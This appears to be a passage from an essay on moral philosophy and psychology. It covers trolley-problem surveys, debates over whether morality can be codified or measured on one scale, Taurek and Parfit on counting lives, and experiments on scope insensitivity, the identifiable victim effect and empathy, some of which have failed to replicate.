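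Greene accepts that intuitions can be intelligent but thinks Railton's emphasis is too optimistic. To learn good intuitions, people need examples like the cases they will face later and feedback that reflects what they actually value. Learning to fish in the Caribbean doesn't prepare anyone to fish through the ice in Manitoba. Intuitions are also inflexible once learned, since a person can overrule her horror at pushing the man but can't make it go away. Railton agrees that biased experience produces biased intuitions. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* goes further and concludes that philosophers who appeal to an intuition must still give a reason to trust it, however sophisticated the learning behind it.

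Implicit evaluation also differs from calculation in a way that matters for checking a decision, because other people can't go through its steps. The minister's staff can find the missed doses in her spreadsheet, but they couldn't find the same omission by examining her sense that one programme is better.

### What people think saving more lives requires

If moral intuition were a quick estimate of total welfare, people would think that John, standing at the trolley lever, must save the five. Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, tested this in five online studies, each with 100 people in the United States. Each person read one of two versions of the story, assigned at random, and answered one yes-or-no question. Where two percentages appear below, they are results for the same question in two studies.

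| Question | Said yes |
|---|---|
| Is it acceptable to turn the trolley from five people towards one? | 70%, 72% |
| Is it required to turn it from five people towards one? | 36%, 36% |
| Is it required to turn it from five people onto an empty track? | 92% |
| Is it acceptable to turn it from one person towards another? | 28%, 22% |
| Is it acceptable to turn it from one painting towards another? | 60% |
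| Is it acceptable to turn it from one person towards five? | 18% |
| Is it required to turn it from one person towards five? | 14% |

A simple utilitarian would say that John is required to save the five, and that swapping one life for another is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. Most participants disagreed on both points. Almost all of them thought he had to save the five when doing so would harm nobody, so they weren't sceptical about duties in general. They were also much more willing to swap the paintings than the people, which a general dislike of interfering doesn't explain.

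Sheskin and Baumard conclude that people normally treat saving more lives as permitted but not required. The figures support a slightly weaker claim. Each participant answered only one of the two questions, but anyone who thinks an act is required presumably thinks it's acceptable too. If the groups were alike, then about 36 per cent thought that John must pull the lever, 34 per cent that he may but needn't, and 30 per cent that he mustn't. Most people would therefore say that pulling the lever is acceptable, and most would say that it isn't required, but only about a third would say both. Some participants also seem not to have read carefully, since 14 per cent said that John was required to kill four extra people.

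The word "required" probably matters as well. When Railton asked his students whether you *should* pull the lever, 85 per cent said yes. People may think John should do it but hesitate to say he must, because that sounds like blaming him if he can't bring himself to kill somebody. Even so, a utilitarian would find it hard to explain why so few people accept an equal swap.

Sheskin and Baumard suggest two other explanations. People may want to increase welfare only in ways that are fair to everyone involved, or they may avoid causing an obvious harm for which others could condemn them. Under either explanation, intuition would not be an estimate of total welfare.

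None of this refutes utilitarianism as a criterion of rightness, since most people could be mistaken about what John must do. Hare could even welcome the results. A strong reluctance to kill is the sort of principle he wanted people to learn, and someone who has learned it well should hesitate at the lever. But if 90 per cent had answered that John must pull it, Hare could have welcomed that too, as a sign of concern for the five. The experiments therefore do little to test his view, though they do count against anyone who trusts intuition because they think it already reflects utilitarian calculation.

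## Whether morality can be put into rules or on one scale

Hare's archangel could settle any moral question by applying one principle to everybody's preferences. This assumes that moral knowledge can be put into a rule and that everything that matters can be measured on one scale. People often argue about these assumptions together, but either could be true without the other. A religious code may forbid both lying and theft but give no measure of how much worse one is than the other. A magistrate may feel sure that one offence is about twice as serious as another without knowing a rule that gives that figure.

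### McDowell's argument against a code

The first dispute is about codifiability, or whether moral knowledge can be stated in rules that give the right verdict without further judgement. McDowell, who described kindness as a sensitivity to what situations require, thinks nobody could codify an adult's moral outlook. He follows Aristotle, who said that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. McDowell argues that however carefully someone drafts her rules, she will meet cases in which applying them mechanically seems wrong to her. This can happen even if she hasn't changed her mind, because he thinks no formula could capture her view.

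Plato's *Republic* has an early example of a rule that needs exceptions. It seems right to return what you have borrowed, but suppose a friend lends you a knife, goes mad, and asks for it back. You add an exception for owners who have lost their minds. Then a sane owner wants his knife so that he can stab his brother, and you add an exception for owners who plan to harm somebody. The next owner is a surgeon, and you have to decide whether an operation that will probably fail counts as harm. McDowell expects that even if someone does find a universal formula, it will contain words that have hard cases of their own.

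This argument works only if the reader agrees that the codes fail. Brad Hooker, who opposes McDowell's side, accepts that many people find this persuasive, and in *Moral Particularism* (1999) he lists among particularism's attractions the thought that every attempt to write down strictly ranked moral rules has ended in something implausible. But past failures don't prove that the next attempt will fail. A utilitarian will also deny that her own rule, that people should do whatever does the most good, has failed. If the result strikes someone as wrong, she can say the reaction is mistaken. McDowell suspects that utilitarians believe there must be a decision procedure because they find the alternative frightening. That might explain why they hold the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

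### The pupil who writes 1004

McDowell thinks people insist on a code because they wrongly assume that anyone who judges consistently must be following a principle that somebody could state. He argues against this assumption with an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

A teacher tells a pupil to start at 2 and keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and reaches 1000 without a mistake. Then he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he can't see what he has done wrong, because he thinks he is going on in the same way as before.

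A pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 500 correct numbers, up to 1000, and then starts adding 4. Even if he never understood the rule, those numbers couldn't have revealed it, because they fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4". He might even have said "I'm adding 2 each time" and meant the longer rule. More examples wouldn't settle which rule he meant, since any finite list of numbers fits infinitely many rules. People tend to picture understanding as a mechanism in the mind that has already fixed what comes after 1000. McDowell replies that nothing the pupil said or did before 1000 could show that he had the right mechanism.

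McDowell doesn't want teachers to worry about this. They are right to be confident that the next pupil will write 1002. He thinks their confidence rests on shared responses, such as a sense of what is similar to what, and not on a hidden mechanism. The American philosopher Stanley Cavell called these responses a "whirl of organism", and found it terrifying that speech and sanity rest on nothing more. McDowell compares this fear to vertigo. He thinks we comfort ourselves by imagining that rules are rails that keep us on course.

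The argument applies to arithmetic as much as to ethics. A proof that 1002 comes next is still compelling, but anyone who follows it relies on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. So people can't dismiss moral judgement just because it depends on seeing similarities that no rule spells out. McDowell does admit that ethics has many hard cases, by which he means disagreements that argument can't resolve, while mathematics has none.

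That difference limits what the pupil can prove. "Add 2" is still an excellent rule, which a teacher can state in two words and use to check every answer. If moral rules depended on shared responses only as much as "add 2" does, that would be no objection to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) remarks that Kantians would have no reason to worry if the categorical imperative turned out to have the same standing as a basic rule of logic. Wittgenstein's example removes one reason for thinking that there must be a moral code, but the case against a code still has to come from examples like the borrowed knife.

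### Whether agreement requires a pattern

In 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against the idea that morality is "shapeless", meaning that the acts we correctly call wrong share nothing that we could describe in non-moral terms. Children hear a limited number of acts called right or wrong, and then use the words for new acts, mostly as other people do. The three philosophers argued that this would be very hard to explain if the acts had nothing in common for the children to pick up. According to *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), they thought shapelessness violated the platitude that words apply to things because of how the things are.

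Their paper, *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, opens with an example of plain facts changing a moral judgement. We hear that somebody broke a promise and decide that he did wrong. Then we learn that he had to break it to save a life, and we take the judgement back. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first opinion.

McDowell had anticipated an argument of this kind. If a pupil learns by finding a formula, he has to guess from a few examples a formula that even his teacher can't state. McDowell finds that harder to believe than what it was meant to explain. He thinks that people with a common nature and way of life can simply become sensitive to new similarities after seeing a few cases. Jokes seem to work like this. Friends who learned what is funny from different jokes often laugh at the same new one, and the jokes may have nothing in common except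 that they make such people laugh.

Everyone in this debate accepts that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So an enormous list could correctly pair every possible situation with a moral verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that such a list wouldn't count as a set of principles, because it would be full of irrelevant details and would explain nothing.

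A moral code could be much shorter than that list and still much longer than a short rule. Suppose only 20 yes-or-no facts can affect whether an act is wrong. They can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. If each fact always counts by the same amount in the same direction, 20 weights and a cut-off are enough to give every verdict. If the effect of one fact can also depend on another, as the effect of a promise may depend on whether somebody forced it, the code needs up to 190 more numbers, one for each pair of facts. If the verdict on each combination can be independent of the rest, the code needs a table with more than a million lines.

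A child who has seen a few hundred examples can't have memorised the million lines, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right that she has learned something simpler. But she might have learned the version with 210 weights without being able to write any of them down. People can recognise a friend's face in a crowd even if they couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to find her. Speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical even if they have never heard of the rule it breaks. So a pattern can guide people who can't state it, but codifiability requires a pattern that they can state and use.

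People who can't explain their judgements can sometimes learn to, as the nurses in the newborn unit did once interviewers had helped them name the signs they were using. Someone with good moral judgement may also be able to explain more of it than she thinks if asked about particular cases. Even an incomplete list of what she looks for would help a beginner.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher, has gone further than McDowell with a view called particularism. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker defines a particularist as someone who holds that no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could account for all the truths about right and wrong, so that it is "judgment all the way down".

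Dancy explains his position in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. He first considers absolute rules, such as the rule that breaking a promise is always wrong. Two such rules can't conflict, because if an act is wrong under one and right under the other, one of them is false. But people do face good reasons on both sides of a question. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross had allowed for this in 1930 with weaker rules. He thought a promise always counts in favour of doing what you promised, although other things may count for more.

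Dancy thinks that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case, no reason in another, and a reason against it in a third. He compares this with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it's red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it's a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks that moral reasons behave the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it may count in favour if you want to protest against an unjust law. It may be considerate to wipe the sweat from a torturer's forehead while he works, but that is no reason to do it. And the rule that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it is little help to someone who has promised not to keep her next three promises.

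Defenders of rules can build these exceptions in by saying that a promise is a reason to act unless the person was forced to make it or promised to do something immoral. Dancy answers that this confuses reasons with the conditions they depend on. The absence of force allows the promise to be a reason to act, but it isn't a further reason itself.

He's right about this, but someone who wants a code can accept the point, because a rule can mention both the reason and the conditions under which it counts, just as the 190 extra numbers allow for facts that affect one another. Kant arguably thought, for example, that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the categorical imperative permits it. Dancy's examples show that short rules fail, but they leave open whether a longer one would work. Against longer rules, he can only ask why anyone expects the list of conditions to end.

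Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge give a reason to expect that morality can be put into principles. A person with full practical wisdom would judge correctly in all sorts of new situations, and they argue that this would be impossible unless a limited number of considerations affected one another in regular ways. Critics answer that no actual person is so wise, and that even very good judges might fail in circumstances unlike any they had met. On their view, we can explain this more limited success without a complete set of principles.

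Dancy thinks people can learn from experience. A teenager who discovers that tact mattered in one conversation should look out for it in the next, but shouldn't conclude that it must matter there too. The same advice applies to anyone who uses a formula with fixed weights. Dancy compares measuring one reason on its own to judging a footballer's contribution by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the field. A council that gives families points for damp walls and for a child with asthma will go wrong if it just adds them, because damp is much worse for a child who has asthma.

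A particularist can still do sums. The health minister might decide that nothing about her two programmes makes one patient's life count for more than another's, and then multiply. She can do this without a rule that lives count equally in every possible case, because they only need to count equally in this one.

### Rules with exceptions

Most people who live by moral rules don't expect them to be exceptionless, and some philosophers have tried to say what such rules mean. Richard Holton suggests that "lying is wrong" is short for "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it's wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one in the case at hand. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that lying is wrong in normal conditions, which don't include a murderer at the door asking where your friend is hiding, or a game in which everyone has agreed to bluff. Ravi Thakral compares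 moral rules with sentences such as "tigers have stripes", which an albino tiger doesn't refute. Some of these sentences allow far more exceptions than others, such as "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", which is true even though most mosquitoes don't carry it.

Rules like these aren't a strict code, because someone has to judge whether the present case is an exception. But a beginner can start from them, and anyone who wants to break one has to justify it. A salesman who wants to lie to a customer has to explain how the customer resembles a murderer or a poker player. Without the rule, he could more easily persuade himself that his case was special. Dancy admits that this is a real worry, since there is always some difference between what a person wants to do and a plain duty.

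Particularism might be true and still be bad advice for most people. A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that ordinary people may do better with a simpler public code, even if archangels wouldn't need one. Dancy objects that morality isn't a device set up for a purpose. He may be right, but his objection concerns what makes acts right. A person can agree with him and still keep a rule against lying because she knows she easily finds excuses to lie.

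### Values as amounts of one thing

The second dispute is about whether people could compare everything that matters morally on a single scale. Socrates wanted such a scale in the *Protagoras*. In her chapter on the dialogue in *The Fragility of Goodness*, Martha Nussbaum (2001) connects this wish with Plato's fear of luck. People who love a particular person or city can lose something that nothing else replaces. If everything good were an amount of one thing, they could make up any loss with more of that thing.

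If there were only one kind of good, there would also be no temptation. Nobody offered either 50 or 200 identical coins takes the 50 because a desire for coins overcame him. Nussbaum thinks Socrates' argument works only if people see all their goods as this similar, and that seeing them this way would change people. A woman who thought of her husband as a quantity of pleasure would have no reason to mind exchanging him for an equal quantity. Nussbaum prefers Aristotle's view that friendship, justice and courage are each valuable for what they are, so measuring how much good they contain leaves out what makes each one valuable.

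She also thinks a single scale misdescribes tragic choices. In Greek legend, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Even if the alternative was worse, he ought to feel that he has done something terrible. On a single scale, he would only have given up a smaller amount of good for a larger amount of the same good, and he would have nothing to regret.

A defender of measurement can agree that goods differ in kind and still compare them. People pay in pounds for both roof repairs and violin lessons without thinking the two have much in common. The price measures only how much of one they would give up for the other. Likewise, the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent preferences and don't measure a substance that all good things contain.

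This reply answers most of Nussbaum's case, but it gives up Socrates' hope that measuring values on one scale would end temptation. Suppose a woman rates finishing a report at 10 and an evening with an unhappy friend at 8. The evening can still tempt her, because finishing the report wouldn't give her what time with her friend would. If she stays in to write, she may also owe her friend an apology, and the report's 2-point lead doesn't cancel it.

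### Two careers

This weaker kind of scale still needs a number for every option, so any two options are either equal or one ranks higher than the other. The American philosopher Ruth Chang denies that options always compare this way. Her example in *The possibility of parity* (2002) is the choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving.

Suppose Maya could earn £45,000 a year as an accountant or £30,000 as a skydiving instructor. She knows a lot about both jobs, thinks hard about them, and concludes that neither is better. If that meant they were equally good, an offer of another £500 from the accountants would make accountancy the better job.

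1. Accounting at £45,500 is better than accounting at £45,000.
2. If accounting at £45,000 and skydiving were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
3. So accounting at £45,500 would be better than skydiving.
4. But the extra £500 doesn't settle Maya's choice, and accounting at £45,500 still isn't better than skydiving.
5. So the two original careers weren't equally good.

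Maya may not know which career is better. If her estimates could be wrong by several thousand pounds, she would expect £500 to make no difference. Chang answers with cases in which ignorance seems unlikely, such as judging whether a cup of coffee or a cup of tea tastes better to you. *The small improvement argument* (Espinoza, 2008) also raises the possibility that "better" is vague. There may be no fact about whether accounting is better than skydiving, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

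Some philosophers conclude from such cases that the options can't be compared at all. Chang argues that they can. Maya can compare skydiving with an accounting job at £10,000, which is clearly worse. If the pay rises by £500 at a time, no single rise can turn a pair of jobs she can compare into a pair she can't. After 70 rises the accounting job pays £45,000, so she must be able to compare that with skydiving too. Since neither is better and they aren't equally good, Chang says they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

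The argument's weak point is its assumption about small rises. *Parity and Comparability* objects that it begs the question, since people who think the careers are incomparable will say that one of the 70 rises does make the difference. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) thinks the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". A similar argument would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, from the premise that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else.

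*Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang, 2005) explains why it matters whether we call two careers incomparable or on a par. Maya may have no rational basis for choosing between incomparable careers, but if they are on a par, she has compared them and can be justified in choosing either. This difference is real in theory but would be hard to detect from her behaviour. She can tell, though, that rating each career with a single number gave her the wrong answer about the £500.

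### Ranges in place of single numbers

One response is to give each option a range of values. Joshua Gert proposed that one option is better than another only if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. Suppose accounting has a value of 40 to 60 and skydiving 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so neither is better. But if the £500 rise moves accounting up to 41 to 61, its new range overlaps its old one, so under Gert's rule accounting with the rise is not better than accounting without it. Chang rejects the rule and argues that no reasonable model with one range per option can represent options on a par.

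It works better to apply the range to the weights, which are the rates at which Maya trades one good for another. Suppose that, after allowing for the danger, she would give up at least £10,000 a year for the excitement of skydiving but no more than £20,000, and has no exact figure in between. One option is then better than another if it scores higher at every rate in the range.

| Comparison | If excitement is worth £20,000 | If excitement is worth £10,000 | Result |
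|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting against skydiving | £5,000 behind | £5,000 ahead | Neither is better |
| Accounting with £500 more against skydiving | £4,500 behind | £5,500 ahead | Neither is better |
| Accounting with £500 more against accounting | £500 ahead | £500 ahead | The rise is better |
| Accounting with £6,000 more against skydiving | £1,000 ahead | £11,000 ahead | Accounting is better |

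These are the answers Maya gave, and the table also shows that the accountants would have to offer more than £5,000 extra to settle the matter. So a defender of measurement can accept the small-improvement argument and keep calculating, but he has to admit that some calculations won't show which option is better. He can leave Chang and her critics to decide whether such options are on a par, incomparable or vaguely related, because the table is the same in each case.

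Maya does have to be careful if she makes several choices. She might accept the accounting job with the £500 rise, swap it for skydiving because skydiving isn't worse, and then swap skydiving for the original accounting job because that isn't worse either. She would end up with the same accounting job, but without the £500 rise. She can avoid this by remembering what she has turned down.

Brian Hedden points out a related mistake about groups. Most people accept that an arrangement is better overall if it's better for one person and at least as good for everyone else. Several famous authors have written "not worse" instead of "at least as good", as though the two phrases meant the same thing. Suppose Ann and Ben both feel as Maya does, and either job might come with a £500 rise.

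| Arrangement | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First | Accounting with a rise | Accounting |
| Second | Accounting | Skydiving with a rise |
| Third | Skydiving with a rise | Skydiving |
| Fourth | Skydiving | Accounting with a rise |

The first arrangement is better than the second for Ann and not worse for Ben. The second is better than the third for Ben and not worse for Ann. In the same way, the third beats the fourth and the fourth beats the first, so the mistaken rule ranks the arrangements in a circle. The original rule avoids this because it never applies when one person's two jobs aren't equal but neither is better than the other.

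### David and the five

Maya was choosing for herself. John Taurek thought it a mistake to add up gains and losses that belong to different people, and he would let Jane toss a coin between the five people in the lake and the one. *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) begins with a man who owns some life-saving medicine. David needs all of it, and five strangers need only a fifth each. Most people think the owner should save the five, because five deaths are worse than one.

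Taurek imagines a drug that could save either David or five other people, and asks those who think its owner must save the five what they would say if David were the owner's friend. Many would then allow the owner to save David. But if the five deaths are so much worse that the owner has a duty to prevent them, it's odd that he can escape that duty by liking David more. An army doctor whose duty was to treat five soldiers couldn't escape it that way.

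Next, Taurek supposes that the medicine is David's own. Few people would expect him to die so that the strangers could live. If somebody told him that five deaths were worse than one, he might ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him. Taurek concludes that David may use the medicine to save himself, and that if he may, another owner may use it to save him. Taurek also rejects adding up pain. Many people's minor headaches, he says, don't add up to anyone having a migraine.

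In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that David's permission to save himself is personal. Most of us think a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life. It doesn't follow that a third person, who would lose nothing either way, may save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek's argument would allow this, and Parfit can think of nobody else who accepts it. Similarly, he says, losing someone we love is a great loss to us, so it can excuse us from a duty we would otherwise have.

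Parfit points out that one person might reasonably prefer a single migraine to fifty minor headaches, because the fifty would involve more suffering. Taurek has no trouble understanding that. If fifty people have one such headache each, they together suffer about as much, and "more suffering" means the same thing as before. In both cases, nobody feels all fifty headaches at once, since the one person has them on different days.

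These replies seem right, and they remove most of Taurek's reasons for refusing to count. Parfit's last argument is less convincing. Taurek said that favouring the larger group doesn't show equal concern for each person. Parfit answers that it does: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." But a coin toss also treats everyone equally, since it gives all six the same 1 in 2 chance. If the six didn't know who needed the whole dose, they would all prefer a policy of saving five, which gives each a 5 in 6 chance. David knows that he does, so this argument can't persuade him. Parfit can tell him only that five people's survival matters more than one's, and that a coin toss only moves bad luck from some people to others.

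Parfit's view doesn't require an exact scale. He says comparisons of suffering are always rough, even within one life. The argument for saving five people from death instead of one requires only that the deaths are about equally bad, so someone who agrees with Chang about careers can still count lives.

### What belongs on the scale

Adding up harms is harder to accept when some are much worse than others. Parfit imagines that we can spare one person a day of agony, or spare each of many people a day of minor pain. If agony is about fifty times worse, a thousand days of minor pain involve more suffering in total. Many people would still help the person in agony. Taurek would say this proves that we can't add up the pains of different people. Parfit suggests instead that the total is greater, but that the side with the greatest total doesn't always have the most urgent claim. We might, for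 example, give priority to whoever would be worst off.

He tests that idea by supposing that yesterday the many were all in agony and the one person had only a minor pain. Anyone we don't help today will then have had one day of agony and one of minor pain. Over both days, the one person wouldn't suffer more than any of the others would, so concern for the worst off gives us no reason to put him first, though a calculation based only on today's pain wouldn't show this.

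T. M. Scanlon later gave an example with much larger numbers. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. The engineers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. If his pain is 10,000 times as bad as one viewer's annoyance, the viewers' total annoyance outweighs it once more than 10,000 of them are watching. The arithmetic is correct, but Scanlon thinks the engineers should free Jones at once. He reaches this answer by comparing Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, without adding up the annoyance.

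The health minister might face a similar question if an adviser wanted to count shorter queues as well as lives saved. Some people may lose a day's wages by waiting, though queues may sound as trivial as an interrupted match. She is unlikely to know about the lost wages unless somebody has talked to these people at the clinics.

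## Where unaided judgement goes wrong

The health minister could learn from people at the clinics what they lose by waiting in a queue. Those conversations wouldn't necessarily help her compare a queue of 2,000 people with one of 200,000. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on how people respond to numbers like these when nobody asks them to calculate. Only some of the best-known results have held up.

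### Two hundred thousand birds

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to use opinion surveys to put a price on the damage, and it paid for research into whether such surveys work. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues questioned 1,205 adults in two shopping malls near Atlanta. They described migrating waterfowl dying in ponds of waste oil, and asked how much each household would pay, through higher prices, for nets to cover the ponds. They told each person, at random, that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

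The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups. Even if the extra $8 is real, people offered on average only a tenth more for a hundred times as many birds. These figures leave out 29 per cent of the answers, mostly from people who named no sum or objected to the question.

Each person saw only one of the three numbers, and a shopper who has never thought about waterfowl may not know whether 2,000 is a lot. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that the questionnaire also described the numbers as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent, and about 2 per cent of the bird population. Someone who went by the percentage would have seen a small amount in any of the three versions.

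Carson, an economist who defends such surveys, still counts this one as evidence that people can ignore quantity. He denies that they always do, citing more than thirty other tests on separate groups, and thinks clearer questions usually solve the problem. In one of Exxon's other studies, people offered about $29 on average to protect one wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57. They clearly offered more for all the areas, but less than three times as much for about ten times the land.

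But people needn't pay ten times as much for ten times as much wilderness, because they have limited budgets and may care more that some wilderness survives than about how much does. The same could be true of birds. This excuse is much weaker when the numbers refer to human lives and the money isn't their own.

### A share of the lives at risk

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 162 students whether a small country should send a plane with water-purifying equipment to various camps of Rwandan refugees. The camps differed in size, but the plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day at any of them. For camps of 11,000 people, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 on average and chose to send the plane 93 per cent of the time. For camps of 250,000, the rating fell to 4.54 and they sent it 59 per cent of the time.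 These results exclude students who wrongly thought that the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp.

The plane would meet 45 per cent of a small camp's need for clean water but only 2 per cent of a large one's, so the help probably seemed hopelessly inadequate in the large camp. The researchers considered two sounder reasons to prefer the small camps: refugees in a large camp might riot over scarce water, or catch the disease again from one another. Both dangers would be greatest where few people had clean water, but the students marked down the large camps just as much when other countries were already meeting 93 per cent of the need.

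They also took surprisingly little notice of probability. Some planes had equipment that was certain to work, and others had equipment with only a 60 per cent chance of working. The lower chance cuts the expected number of people kept alive from 1,500 a day to 900, but the average rating fell only from 5.67 to 5.33. Ratings don't have to fall in proportion to lives, but the size of the camp affected them far more, even though it made no difference to how many people the plane would save.

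In another of their experiments, 165 students imagined running a charity and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65 per cent required the treatment to save more lives when the disease was more common. The third column of the table gives this group's median answers. Afterwards, all the students saw how many lives each of the three treatments would save, and ranked the treatments.

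| Disease | Deaths last year | Fewest lives that would justify $10 million | Lives the treatment would save |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 160,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| C | 290,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

By the standards in the third column, treatment A should be funded and treatment C shouldn't, even though C saves twice as many people. But when the students saw the treatments side by side, they most often ranked them by the number of lives saved, and only about 16 per cent ranked them by the share of victims saved. Few students therefore seem to have believed on reflection that a life matters less when the disease is common, and many of their first answers were mistakes by their own standards.

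*Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports repetitions of two of the refugee experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The experiment with the planes gave the same result both times. In the original version of the other, 54 students compared water programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees with projects for roads or jobs. The students favoured the programme for the smaller camp, but people in all three repetitions favoured the one for the larger camp.

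The size of the camp affects people's judgements, but the direction of the effect depends on the wording of the question. This is hardly more reassuring than a consistent bias, which people could at least learn to correct.

### One child or eight

*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes compassion that levels off as the number of victims rises from compassion that falls. A fall would be more disturbing, because people would be less willing to help when there were more victims. The most striking evidence of a fall came from two Israeli psychologists, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov.

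In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported asking just over a hundred students at the Hebrew University how much they would contribute to an expensive treatment. Some were asked about one sick child and others about a group of eight, but the total needed was the same. Some students also saw the children's names, ages and pictures. These details made people willing to give more to a single child but not to the group, and they were willing to give more to one identified child than to eight. Yudkowsky cited this research in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*.

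Another team repeated the experiment in 2019 with 1,835 Americans, who imagined having $5 to give. They offered about $3 on average, and it made no reliable difference whether they read about one child or eight, or whether they saw names and pictures. Many people offered the full $5, so the limit may have hidden some differences. Still, this much larger experiment does not support the idea that people care less about eight children than about one. It fits the idea that compassion levels off, because people offered no more when the same total would have saved eight lives instead of one.

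The one difference the team found was that people offered somewhat less when the children were Russian than when they were American. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but a sick child's nationality has no bearing on how much she needs the drug.

### Rokia

A related experiment with real money, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), compared appeals about one named person with appeals about large numbers. According to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, participants received $5 for filling in a survey about technology and could then give some of it to Save the Children. Stanford GSB (2007) reprinted the appeals. One described Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl in Mali who might starve. The other described food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi and gave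 figures for the maize harvest in Zambia.

People gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, $1.14 after reading the statistics, and $1.43 after reading both. In another version, the researchers first explained that people tend to give more to a single identified victim. This closed the gap, but only because people gave less to Rokia. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes the researchers as saying that insight "seems to breed callousness".

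In the last version, some people first did simple calculations, such as working out how far an object moving at five feet a minute travels in 360 seconds. Others first wrote down how words such as "baby" made them feel. Those who had done the calculations then gave Rokia $1.26 on average, while those who had described their feelings gave her $2.34.

Later research has not supported the basic effect behind these famous results. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online collection of replications, lists a replication by Maximilian Maier and colleagues as failed. They asked roughly a thousand people to make hypothetical donations. Whether the victim was identified explained almost none of the variation in the amounts offered, and only about 0.3 per cent even at the top of the margin of error.

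Other studies support this. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only .05 between identifying a victim and helping. In one experiment with 12,802 people, the correlation was .004. Maier's team reanalysed the 41 results to allow for journals' preference for positive findings, and estimated the correlation at .002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this method pulls estimates towards zero, so a result near zero doesn't prove there is no effect. The objection is fair, but the largest experiments found almost no effect even without the correction.

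Neither the preference for one identified victim nor the preference for one child over eight has held up as a general tendency. Either might still appear with particular appeals or with real money, which neither replication used. The claim that deliberation makes people callous is also in doubt. Small and colleagues found that deliberation mainly reduced the extra generosity towards Rokia, and later researchers couldn't find that extra generosity. Two more modest findings have better support. People's concern often rises much too slowly with the number of lives, or not at all, and when they judge one case at a time they are swayed by the share of victims they can save.

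### Moving one child up the list

Being unfair to particular people is a different failure from not responding to numbers. In 1995, the American psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied unfairness by having 60 students listen to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness. A charity could make the rest of her life more comfortable, but she was on a waiting list behind children who needed help more urgently or had waited longer. The students didn't know that Sheri was fictional.

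The researchers told half of the students to listen to the interview objectively and the other half to imagine how Sheri felt. All of them could then move her ahead of the other children. A third of the objective listeners did so, compared with 73 per cent of those who had imagined her feelings. In a companion experiment, people who favoured somebody they had felt empathy for agreed with the other participants that doing so was less fair. Empathy apparently made them act against their view of what was fair without changing that view.

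Paul Bloom, a psychologist at Yale when he wrote *Against Empathy* (2016), argues that feeling what other people feel is a poor moral guide. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which shows whoever we point it at and leaves everyone else in the dark. Suppose a faulty vaccine makes a little girl very ill, but stopping the vaccinations would lead to the deaths of a dozen other children. Anybody who shares her parents' distress will want to stop the vaccinations. Nobody can feel for the other children in the same way, because nobody knows who they will be. Bloom recommends caring about people without sharing their feelings, and reasoning about how to help them.

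Sympathy can favour one kind of need over another. Small (2010) uses the term "sympathy biases" for cases in which some humanitarian needs arouse disproportionately more sympathy than others, and notes that chronic destitution seems to move people less than sudden devastation. A village that has been hungry for thirty years may therefore get less help than one hit by a flood last week, even if the hungry village is worse off.

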